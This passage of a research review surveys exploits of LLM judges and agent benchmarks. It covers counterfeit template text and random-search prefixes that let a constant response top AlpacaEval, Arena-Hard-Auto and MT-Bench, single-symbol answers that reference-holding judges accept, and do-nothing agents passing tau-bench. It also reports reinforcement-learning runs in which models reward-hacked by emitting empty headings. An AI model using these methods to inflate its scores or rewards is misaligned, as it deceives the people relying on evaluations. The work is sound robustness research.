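The imitation has to be thorough. The length-controlled win rate fell to 38.8% when Zheng and colleagues removed some of the copied headings and formatting, and to 16.9% when they removed more. All three versions included the command to ignore the earlier replies, so most of the effect comes from the resemblance to the template.

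They adapted the idea to the other two benchmarks. For Arena-Hard-Auto, the text imitates the end of a comparison that finished in a tie and then opens a new one. This version scored 67.2%. MT-Bench has no opponent, so the text imitates the end of one grading and the start of another, in which the question asks for nothing and the answer is blank. This version scored 7.75 out of 10.

This is both a failure of outcome validity and a breach of the trust boundary. The grader uses its template to identify what it is grading, and the tested system could rewrite that template from inside its reply. The null model in this study is therefore also an exploit submission, and its score does not estimate how often the judge errs on ordinary replies.

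### Tuning a prefix by random search

The second stage adds a prefix to the text and improves it by trial and error. The prefix consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Random search works as follows:

1. Start with a prefix of filler symbols.
2. Replace one token, chosen at random, with another random token.
3. Insert the new text into judging prompts for several training instructions, and add up the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the judge names the null model as the winner.
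4. Keep the change if the total loss is no higher than the best so far. Otherwise undo it. Return to step 2.

The loss is zero when the judge is certain to choose the null model, about 2.3 when the probability of that choice is 10%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Adding the losses over several instructions favours a prefix that works regardless of the question. The training instructions came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, so the search did not use the benchmarks' own questions.

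The search took only 384 steps with ten training instructions for AlpacaEval 2.0, or 3,840 judgements if each step scores each instruction once. That would cost about $50 at AlpacaEval's advertised price of under $10 for 805 judgements. MT-Bench took only 64 steps with four instructions. The resulting prefixes are gibberish that no person would mistake for an answer.

Random search on a string without the counterfeit task barely raised the GPT-4 judge's probability of choosing it. But a string with the counterfeit task already won often before the search, and the search added 9.7 points to its length-controlled win rate.

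| Benchmark and measure | Constant text, untuned | Constant text, tuned | Best verified entry before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is only 0.4 points, with margins of error of one to two points on each side, so the result is a tie. AlpacaEval also listed community entries, whose results its maintainers had not verified. The best of these had a length-controlled win rate of 78.5%, which the null model beat, and a raw win rate of 77.6%, which the null model fell just short of.

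### Why length control helped the null model

Length control raised the untuned text's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 17.3 points and the tuned text's by 9.6. Zheng and colleagues attribute these gains to the texts being short. They give lengths for Arena-Hard-Auto, where the tuned text had 205 tokens and the best verified entry averaged 662.

A simplified calculation, without the instruction term, shows the size of the effect. If the regression gives the null model a model term of 1.2 and a length term of −0.8, the predicted raw win rate is logistic(0.4), or 60%. Setting the length term to zero raises it to logistic(1.2), or 77%. These are close to the untuned text's actual rates of 59.5% and 76.8%.

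The correction makes sense for an honest model, because a good but brief reply might well have won if it had been longer. Asking the same hypothetical question about a null model isn't useful, since a longer version of an irrelevant text would be just as irrelevant.

The formula also has trouble separating the two explanations in this case. The null model's reply never changes and is much shorter than a typical reference reply, so the tanh function is near its lower limit for most instructions and the length term is almost constant. A regression cannot easily distinguish this from the model term, which is exactly constant. The penalty on φ should push the fit towards the model term, but Dubois and colleagues kept the penalty weak to avoid changing the scores of honest entries.

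The constant response's raw win rate of 76.9% would have beaten every verified entry without any correction. Length control widened the margin, which shows that correcting for one bias can raise the score of a submission that the correction's designers did not have in mind.

### Other judges and the role of instruction-following

Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with four open models as judges. Two were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3-Instruct. For comparison, the table also shows how a real model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored under each judge. All figures are length-controlled win rates.

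| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Constant text, untuned | Constant text, tuned for this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 30.5% | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 43.9% | 0.1% | 95.3% |

The counterfeit task that fooled GPT-4 had almost no effect on these judges by itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less likely to act on a counterfeit instruction because they follow instructions less well in general. They also compared four OpenAI judges, using each model's own AlpacaEval score to measure how well it follows instructions. The higher a judge's score, the more probability it gave to the null model.

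The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Zheng and colleagues wrote the text with GPT-4-1106-Preview in mind, so that judge was unsurprisingly the most vulnerable of the four. The two Llama models give conflicting evidence. The larger one responded to the counterfeit task when the null model came first, and the smaller one responded in neither position, yet the null model's overall win rate was lower under the larger judge.

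Tuning removed the differences, and all four open judges ended above 95%. Their weaker ability to follow instructions had protected them only from the handwritten text. But they needed a much longer search than GPT-4 did. Against the Llama judges, it ran for 8,192 steps with eight instructions, about 17 times as many judgements. The figures of 95% and 86.5% therefore don't show that Llama-3 is easier to fool than GPT-4.

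When Zheng and colleagues let the search use AlpacaEval's own test instructions, the win rates under the Llama judges rose to 99.8% and 99.4%, only about four points higher than without them.

A judge can agree well with people on ordinary replies and still fail on a constant response. On about 650 examples that people had also rated, Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a GPT-4 judge and 65.7% for an individual human. Yet it preferred a tuned constant response to GPT-4's replies almost every time.

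A text tuned for one judge may be useless against another. When Zheng and colleagues submitted their GPT-4 texts to GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the untuned text's score fell from 76.8% to 13.5% and the tuned text's from 86.5% to 0.4%. The search had evidently found quirks specific to GPT-4. Changing a benchmark's judge would probably defeat an existing text, but a cheater could run the search again against the new judge.

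The exploit also works when added to real answers. Zheng and colleagues appended their text to GPT-3.5's ordinary replies and, after tuning, got win rates above 90% under both Llama judges. Such an entry would contain an answer to each question, but anyone who read it would still notice the appended text. None of these experiments is evidence that real entrants have done this.

### Defences that failed

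One defence is to keep the judging template secret. To test it, Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of AlpacaEval's template, tuned a text on them, and then submitted it under the official template, which the search had not used. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the text's length-controlled win rate was 92.1%, slightly below the 95.4% achieved when the search had access to the official template.

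The paraphrases changed the sentences that explain the task but kept the headings, the field names, the labels and the order of the parts. The counterfeit task imitates those features, so it still fitted the template. The experiment shows that publishing a reworded template reveals the layout. It doesn't show what would happen if a benchmark kept a completely different layout secret, and it doesn't cover GPT-4 as a judge, where the handwritten structure mattered far more than it did with Llama-3-8B.

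The other defence in the main experiments was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so random strings score high. Zheng and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, a small older model, over windows of 32 tokens, so that a short burst of gibberish would stand out. They set the threshold at the highest value found in any of the reference model's replies, so the filter would reject none of them. The untuned text passed, and its win rate stayed at 76.8%. It contains little that such a filter could detect, because repeated symbols, plain English and standard formatting are all fairly predictable. A stricter threshold might catch more, but would also reject some genuine replies.

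Two further defences had some effect:

- A reminder in the judge's prompt to prioritise the first instruction lowered the length-controlled win rate of the untuned text from 76.8% to 62.5%. That is still above the best verified entry.
- SmoothLLM, a method that makes random changes to the characters of a text before the model reads it, brought the win rate to almost zero when it inserted or swapped 20% of the characters. The damage to the copied formatting presumably breaks the imitation. But swapping just 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's ordinary replies also reduced that model's win rate to almost zero, which makes the method useless for ranking.

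Later work has tried to separate the reply from the template more firmly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight defences on machine translation, using poor translations with added text meant to raise their scores. One defence was adapted from StruQ, which puts the trusted instructions and the untrusted reply in separate marked sections and deletes those marks from anything an entrant submits.

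| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Reduction (percentage points) | Normal function retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenization (splitting words into unusual fragments) | 16.8% | 42.9 | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter over short windows | 21.7% | 38.1 | 40.0% |
| A second language model that screens replies | 27.3% | 32.4 | 66.7% |
| StruQ adaptation | 59.8% | 6.5 | 84.1% |
| Delimiters around the reply | 61.1% | −1.4 | 93.4% |

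For the two methods that screen replies, the last column is the share of harmless replies that they let through. For the others, it measures how well they preserve the judge's scores on harmless replies. The defences that stopped most attacks also harmed ordinary grading the most. Simple delimiters did not help, as one would expect if entrants can imitate them.

The StruQ adaptation brought a disappointingly small gain, but it does not fully test StruQ because it changes only the format of the prompt. The original also trains the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted section. Without that training, a judge may still follow those instructions despite the special marks.

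### Newer judges and newer versions of the benchmarks

The 86.5% result comes from one judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, released in 2023. No published study appears to have rerun the null-model experiment on these benchmarks with a judge from 2025 or 2026.

Li and colleagues provide the closest later evidence. They tested 15 attacks, including Zheng and colleagues' method, and later extended their tests to GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. They applied the attacks to poor but genuine answers, which is easier than winning with a constant response. Across seven of the attacks, 82.8% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5 and 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B. An attack counted as successful if it raised the score at all after an adjustment for any real change in quality. The average adjusted rise was about 2.6 points out of ten for gpt-oss-120B but only about 1.2 for GPT-5.

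Under one attack, which tells the judge to ignore the earlier context, the scores given by gpt-oss-120B rose by an average of 8.6 points out of ten. Zheng and colleagues had no success with a similar command against GPT-4-1106-Preview. Although gpt-oss-120B was grading single answers and GPT-4-1106-Preview was comparing pairs, the contrast is a reason not to assume that newer judges resist older attacks.

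Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for judges with stronger reasoning or special training in grading. The wording of the template mattered greatly. One of their attacks, which imitates a completed task as the null model's text does, succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time under a plain template and 96.3% under Arena-Hard's. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate fell from 6.7% under the plain template to 0.0% under Arena-Hard's. An evaluator therefore has to test the combination of judge and template that the leaderboard will use.

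*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent small open judges are still vulnerable to instructions hidden in replies, and that their vulnerability does not depend on size alone. Its attacks carried over between open models 50–63% of the time, much better than Zheng and colleagues' texts did from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. A cheater may therefore not always need access to the leaderboard's judge.

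AlpacaEval's maintainers seem to have responded by labelling the null model. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from the software company Klu, the official results file marks it as adversarial and lists it as the highest entry, at 86.46%. The benchmark may not have changed much since. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects, checked the project in March 2025, its last recorded update was in December 2024. AlpacaEval's documentation does advise against using it in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

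Arena-Hard-Auto has changed more. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project, describes a version 2.0 with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges. The new prompts don't hinder a constant response, since it ignores the prompt. The 2024 texts would probably do worse with the new judges, given how badly they transferred to GPT-3.5. Whether version 2.0 is any safer depends on how a text written and tuned for its judges would score.

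## Near-empty answers accepted by judges that hold the reference answer

Several widely used LLM judges often accept a response that consists of a single colon, even when they are given the correct answer. Many benchmarks use judges this way, providing a question, the correct answer and a system's response, and asking whether the response reaches that answer. This looks easier than choosing between two chatbot replies because the judge only has to compare the response with the answer, not solve the problem.

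### The comparison task

Programs that compare an answer with the reference answer reject too many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on answers to maths problems. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on the hardest dataset the checkers accepted only about 78% of the correct answers. If the reference answer is "3 hours", a rule-based checker may reject "180 minutes", which an LLM judge would usually accept.

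We can write the judge as a function

J(q, a*, r) ∈ {yes, no}

where q is the question, a* is the reference answer and r is the response. Let r₀ be a null model's fixed response. If r₀ contains no answer, every yes is a mistake, so the null model's score on n questions is the judge's false positive rate for that response:

floor score = (number of questions with J(q, a*, r₀) = yes) / n

This should be zero. There are no options to guess from, so luck cannot excuse a higher score.

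Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid that applies the rules first and uses the model to judge only the responses that the rules reject. This recovers many correct answers but does not protect against a null model, because a worthless response always fails the rules and so always reaches the judge.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across the problem while training a 7-billion-parameter model, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward came from a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had the reference answers.

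The trained model stopped answering questions. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were the same two-word heading announcing a thought process, with nothing after it. Nearly all the rest were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. Nobody had designed an attack. The model had occasionally produced the heading, the judge had rewarded it, and training then made it more frequent.

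### Ten responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were English openers: the thought-process heading, a promise to work step by step, and the word "solution". The last three were the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

The questions and reference answers come from five datasets. GSM8K has school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and AIME has 933 harder problems from an American olympiad qualifier. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover a range of academic subjects. The table compares ten judges, and its last column shows how accurately each one grades the responses in VerifyBench, a separate benchmark for judges of this kind.

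| Judge | Mean false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
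| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts more than four times as many worthless responses. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore gives no reason to prefer one judge over the other.

Qwen2.5-72B and both Llama judges accepted the thought-process heading alone as a correct answer on 67–91% of questions, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o's highest acceptance rate was 53.6%, for the promise to work step by step on GSM8K. On the same dataset it accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time, a colon 24.4% and a comma 0.3%. General-Verifier was even more erratic. On MATH, it accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time but a full stop only 1.3%, so an auditor who tried only the full stop would have missed the problem.

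Responses other than these ten can also fool judges. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the three English openers, then tested six of those on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted the most successful one, a slight rewording of the step-by-step promise, on half of GSM8K.

### Possible explanations

One explanation is leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge as giving the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise saying "correct" with probability P₊. For GPT-4 the estimates are 0.87 and 0.69, so it would accept about (1 − 0.87) × 0.69 = 9% of wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B they are 0.77 and 0.82, which gives about 19%. Judges therefore tend to err towards acceptance, but these estimates come from ordinary answers, and 19% is far below the 77% of blanks and openers that the closely related Llama-3-8B accepted. Leniency probably contributes,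 but it does not explain why a judge would accept an empty answer more readily than a wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues offer a different account, based on the size of the judge. They tested the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the false positive rate went up, down and up again:

- The 0.5B model had the lowest rate. They suggest that it matches text literally and says no to anything that looks different. It is also useless as a judge, since it hardly agrees with human graders beyond chance.
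- At 1.5B and 3B the rate rose sharply. These models may notice loose similarities in meaning without being able to check them.
- At 7B and 14B it fell, perhaps because the models could compare answers precisely.
- At 32B and 72B it rose again. The suggestion here is that a large model solves the question itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and says yes without paying much attention to the response.

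Only the last of these ideas has been tested. If the judge is solving the question, hiding the question should make it accept fewer near-empty answers. With the question hidden, Qwen2.5-72B's mean acceptance rate for these answers fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME.

Other results fit the self-solving explanation less well. On NaturalReasoning, hiding the question lowered the acceptance rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. Hiding the question also cut the rate for the 7B model, which supposedly wasn't solving the questions anyway. And if judges accept a blank because they got the answer right themselves, they should accept blanks more often on easy questions. GPT-4o does (21.5% on GSM8K, 3.6% on AIME), as do GPT-o1 and Qwen2.5-72B. Claude 4 Sonnet does the opposite (4.7% on GSM8K, 28.2% on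 AIME), even though Claude was the judge the researchers had sometimes seen solving the question itself. Llama-3-70B also accepts slightly more blanks on the harder problems. Self-solving may partly explain the results for some judges. The size pattern doesn't seem to be general either, since Llama-3-8B is about as large as the best Qwen judges but is one of the worst in the table.

Hiding the question from the judge does not reliably fix the problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also left the question out, but used a differently worded prompt that explicitly told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still accepted the thought-process heading on 86% of 471 maths problems, compared with 12.1% of MATH problems under Zhao and colleagues' prompt without the question. The problems differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap.

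### Step-by-step judging and voting

Asking a model to reason before it gives a verdict often improves its judgement, and so does taking a majority vote over several attempts. Zhao and colleagues combined the two, with five attempts per response. The table shows the mean false positive rate before and after.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 15.2% → 23.9% |
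| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 62.3% → 34.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 76.6% → 66.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B went from one of the safer judges to one of the worst, plausibly because a judge told to reason about an easy word problem starts solving it, which is the cause of error under the self-solving hypothesis. The experiment changed the prompt and the voting at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

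Majority voting reduces random mistakes but amplifies consistent ones. If a judge accepts a blank with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time, but if the probability is 0.7, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. In practice, the five attempts come from the same model with little randomness, so they mostly repeat one another. A panel of different models would help less than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judges make such similar errors that they provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

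### Retraining judges on worthless answers

A more direct remedy is to show the judge worthless answers during training. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They picked 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the task ("To solve the problem, we need to find…") without solving any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original set, and trained two judges on the combined data. These judges, called Master-RMs, have 7 and 32 billion parameters.

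On the ten content-free responses, the two judges had mean false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.8%, and neither judge's rate exceeded 5.4% for any response on any dataset. None of the ten responses was in the added data. The judges were also 94.5% and 95.2% accurate on ordinary answers in VerifyBench.

But the right comparison for the 7B version is Multi-sub RM, a judge from the team that created the original 160,000 examples. Its mean rate was already 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary training as a judge. Training on the truncated sentences removed much of the remaining error, including the occasional rate of 11.5%.

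Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested whether the repair holds against new strings. Their search gives a general-purpose judge a question, finds that model's most likely openings for a solution, up to seven tokens long, and tries each as a complete response. The results are mostly fragments that a language model might write, unlike the gibberish prefixes that Zheng and colleagues tuned against GPT-4.

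The researchers then tried strings found on other models against the 7B Master-RM. They counted a question as a failure if the model accepted any string in the pool. The failure rate was 9.6% on MATH, 8.9% on GSM8K and just over 2% on AIME and Multi-subject RLVR, compared with almost zero for the original ten strings. Multi-sub RM had similar rates, 10.8% on MATH and 9.2% on GSM8K, so the 20,000 extra examples gave very little protection against new kinds of strings.

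These rates overstate what a null model could score, because a null model must give the same string for every question and the test allowed a different one for each. However, the search for strings used other judges, and a search against Master-RM itself might find more effective ones.

Li, Wu and Liu also used their strings to retrain judges. For Qwen3-30B, the share of questions on which some unfamiliar string succeeded fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. For Omni-Judge, training on strings drawn at random from the pool did not help (30.4% before, 32.3% after). Most of that pool consisted of two kinds of string, and the judge had learned little about the rest. Drawing equally from nine kinds brought the rate down to 10.0%. Training on ten strings spread across the kinds gave 4.0%, while training on fifty, most of them from the two common kinds, gave 99.9%. The variety of worthless answers evidently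 matters more than the number, though each of these results comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

### Phrases that raise any score

The idea of a universal trick for LLM judges is older than the work on judges that hold reference answers. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise any text's score when appended. The judges had no reference answer and rated summaries and chat replies from 1 to 5.

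The greedy search tried every word in an English vocabulary, kept the one that raised the average score most, and then looked for the next word. It needed only 40 summaries or 24 chat replies as training data. With four added words, the average score given by FlanT5-xl, a small open model, rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies.

Phrases found using FlanT5-xl also worked on other judges, including GPT-3.5. They transferred well when the judge rated how naturally a chat reply continued the conversation, but less well when it rated summaries.

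The same search barely affected pairwise judging, raising the probability that FlanT5-xl would prefer the altered text from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase has to work against many different competing texts in a pairwise test, whereas in absolute scoring it only has to mislead the judge about one text. They recommended pairwise comparison as a defence. Eight months later, Zheng and colleagues fooled a pairwise judge with a counterfeit template, so the advice holds only against simple phrases like these.

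Adding text to a real response is also a milder test of judges that hold the reference answer. When Li, Wu and Liu attached their strings to wrong solutions instead of replacing the solutions, the mean false positive rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. It was zero for Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. Blanks may do so well because they contain no answer that contradicts the reference.

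### Newer judges

Several judges newer than the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models in the original study are still easy to fool. Li, Wu and Liu gave such judges the study's ten responses and counted the questions on which each judge accepted at least one. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B did so for 98.3% of questions, Llama-3.3-70B for 98.7% and Gemma-3-4B for 92.2%. On AIME the figures were 81.8%, 32.7% and 41.6%, in the same order.

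Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 as judges on 14 kinds of worthless response. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the thought-process heading on only 3.2% of problems, but it accepted one symbol on 84.7%. That symbol is the judge's one major weakness, and a test with a few popular strings could easily miss it.

The design of the judge seems to matter more than its age. Huang and colleagues distinguish generative judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, from discriminative ones, which give only the verdict. Empty symbols and gibberish fooled all the generative judges they tested, but the discriminative ones were much more robust. Lyu and colleagues also found a discriminative judge to be robust. xVerify, which has only half a billion parameters, accepted each string they tested on at most 0.4% of problems. But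 its developers also trained it specially for this job, and omitting the reasoning is evidently not enough, since Qwen2.5-72B was easy to fool even when it had to answer with just yes or no.

Training a model specifically as a judge can also make it accept more near-empty answers. Huang and colleagues trained a small reasoning model this way. The training raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9% in Lyu and colleagues' measurements, but also raised its acceptance of one single-symbol answer from 13% to 63%.

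The results also depend on how the evaluator runs the judge. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank response on 66.8% of MATH problems, but Li, Wu and Liu found that it accepted none of the same ten responses on MATH. Zhao and colleagues used General-Verifier's default prompt. The discrepancy most likely comes from a difference in the prompt or in how the verdict was read.

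These newer tests cover open models. The proprietary judges in the original study date from 2024 and 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the judges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer now.

### From training rewards to leaderboards

Most of this research concerns training, where a flaw matters only if the model stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues express this as a product:

exposure = responses per training step × how often the model produces the string × how often the judge accepts it

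With 256 responses per step, a string that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. In all 12 training runs that ended in exploitation in the main experiment, the string with the highest exposure took over first. The string with the highest false positive rate took over first in only 6 of them.

A null model gives the same string as every answer, so its score depends only on how often the judge wrongly accepts that string. An entrant who wants to cheat can choose the string that the judge accepts most often. An audit should therefore report the judge's false positive rate on the worst string as well as the average across strings.

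For an honest entrant, the effect on the score depends on how often the system produces such strings. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 in 174,760 responses that their model wrote on its own, so they had to plant the strings in its training data. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every one would add about 0.01 percentage points to the score. But some systems return nothing when they run out of time or tokens. If that happens on 5% of questions and the judge accepts 60% of blanks, the system gains three percentage points. The LLM judge in WebArena has accepted empty replies too.

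An entrant may also exploit a leaderboard's judge unintentionally, if its developer trained the model against that judge or a similar one. In Li, Wu and Liu's experiments with Qwen3-30B as the judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, with the model collecting rewards for wrong answers. Across these runs and ten more on GSM8K, 88% of the wrongly rewarded responses were completely empty. None of the 20 runs with the retrained judge collapsed. A collapsed model could top a leaderboard that uses a vulnerable judge, and its developer might not know why until somebody read the responses.

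Changing the judge is a weaker defence here than it was against Zheng and colleagues' tuned text, because nobody tuned the blank space or the openers for a particular judge, and they work to some extent on models from five companies. Blocking known strings one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their training runs with a rule that rejected one string, and in all four the model ended up exploiting another.

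## Agent benchmarks passed by doing nothing

LLM judges accept near-empty answers because they misjudge the text. A scorer that doesn't evaluate text can also pass an agent that does nothing, if it checks only the final state and the correct final state is the same as the starting state.

### Grading by final state

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read or change a database of reservations or orders. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, grade each conversation as a product:

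reward = database check × text check

Each check gives 0 or 1. The database check passes if the final database is identical to the one the reference solution produces. The text check passes if the agent's messages contain every string the task requires. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64".

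This kind of grading allows for the many ways a conversation can go and prevents an agent from passing just by claiming success. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its scorer, by contrast, checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report, but not the records. An empty data file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones.

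A correct final state doesn't show how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in τ-bench, an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy, and still pass. τ-bench does compare the whole database, so any unwanted change counts as a failure. Zhu and colleagues point out that WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts of the state relevant to the task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and pass.

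A do-nothing agent leaves the database in its starting state, s₀, and sends no messages. If s* is the correct final state, the agent passes a τ-bench task exactly when

s* = s₀ and the task requires no text.

Its floor score is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. On some τ-bench tasks, the agent succeeds by leaving the database unchanged. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls τ-bench's criterion rigorous and describes success as modifying the database to match the expected outcome, which is true of most tasks but not these.

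### The τ-bench result

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks were intentionally impossible. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The task doesn't require the agent to write any text, so an agent that ends the conversation immediately also passes. A do-nothing agent therefore passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks and about 7 of the 115 retail tasks.

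Zhu and colleagues compare its 38% on the airline tasks with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. That figure matches Yao and colleagues' main result of 35.2%, for GPT-4o with function calling, the model's built-in way of using tools. But there are several other GPT-4o results:

- In an experiment on the effect of the policy document, Yao and colleagues give 33.2% for GPT-4o with the document.
- The project page of *τ-bench* later listed 42.0% for GPT-4o with tool calling, which is another name for function calling.
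- The same page listed 36.5% and 32.5% for two methods in which GPT-4o writes its actions as ordinary text.

The do-nothing agent beats all of these results except the 42.0%. Its lead over the 35.2% result is only 1.4 tasks out of 50, and the software around a model can change its score by much more than that. Zhang and colleagues found that switching between τ-bench's four standard agent set-ups changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267, or about 27 percentage points.

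Comparing the do-nothing agent with all 12 models in Yao and colleagues' main results is therefore more informative than comparing it with GPT-4o alone. Its 38% on the airline tasks would have put it first, because no model scored that high. On the retail tasks it would have come last, below the weakest model's 14.8%. The paper also reports an average that weights the two domains equally, on which the do-nothing agent gets 22%, ahead of five of the 12 models.

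The do-nothing agent ranks even higher on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. Most agents are inconsistent, so their scores fall as k rises. The best airline entry on the project page, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 46.0% for one attempt, 32.6% for two and 22.5% for four. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any k and leads from k = 2 onwards.

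Some stronger models have also scored below this 38% floor. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks with a general-purpose agent program. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven entries fell below the floor, including GPT-5 at 30%, o3 at 20% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. These agents can clearly do things that an idle program can't, but they failed many of the tasks that required a change and must also have failed some that required none.

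The floor may also have inflated some weak models' scores. Yao and colleagues consider the airline domain harder than retail, and GPT-4 Turbo's score drops from 57.7% on retail to 32.4% on airline. Mixtral 8x22B's score instead rises from 17.7% to 31.6%, nearly matching GPT-4 Turbo's. One plausible explanation is that weak agents often fail to complete any change, and airline tasks reward this much more often than retail tasks do. A breakdown of Mixtral's scores by type of task would show whether this is correct.

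### Listing every answer

The do-nothing agent fails τ-bench tasks that leave the database unchanged but require text, such as the answer to a customer's question. But the text check only looks for the required string somewhere in the agent's messages, so an agent can pass by sending the customer the entire database. If the required string is "4", almost any long message would contain it.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that outputs all the data scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. They describe this as a 40% overestimate, but most of it comes from tasks the do-nothing agent already passes. Outputting the data adds only 2 percentage points on airline (one task) and 3.6 on retail (about four tasks). It doesn't help with tasks that also require a change to the database.

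The text check would be harder to exploit if it graded a single final answer or penalised irrelevant data. Zhu and colleagues also recommend making the required answers complex enough that an agent can't guess them.

### Small floors and weak checks

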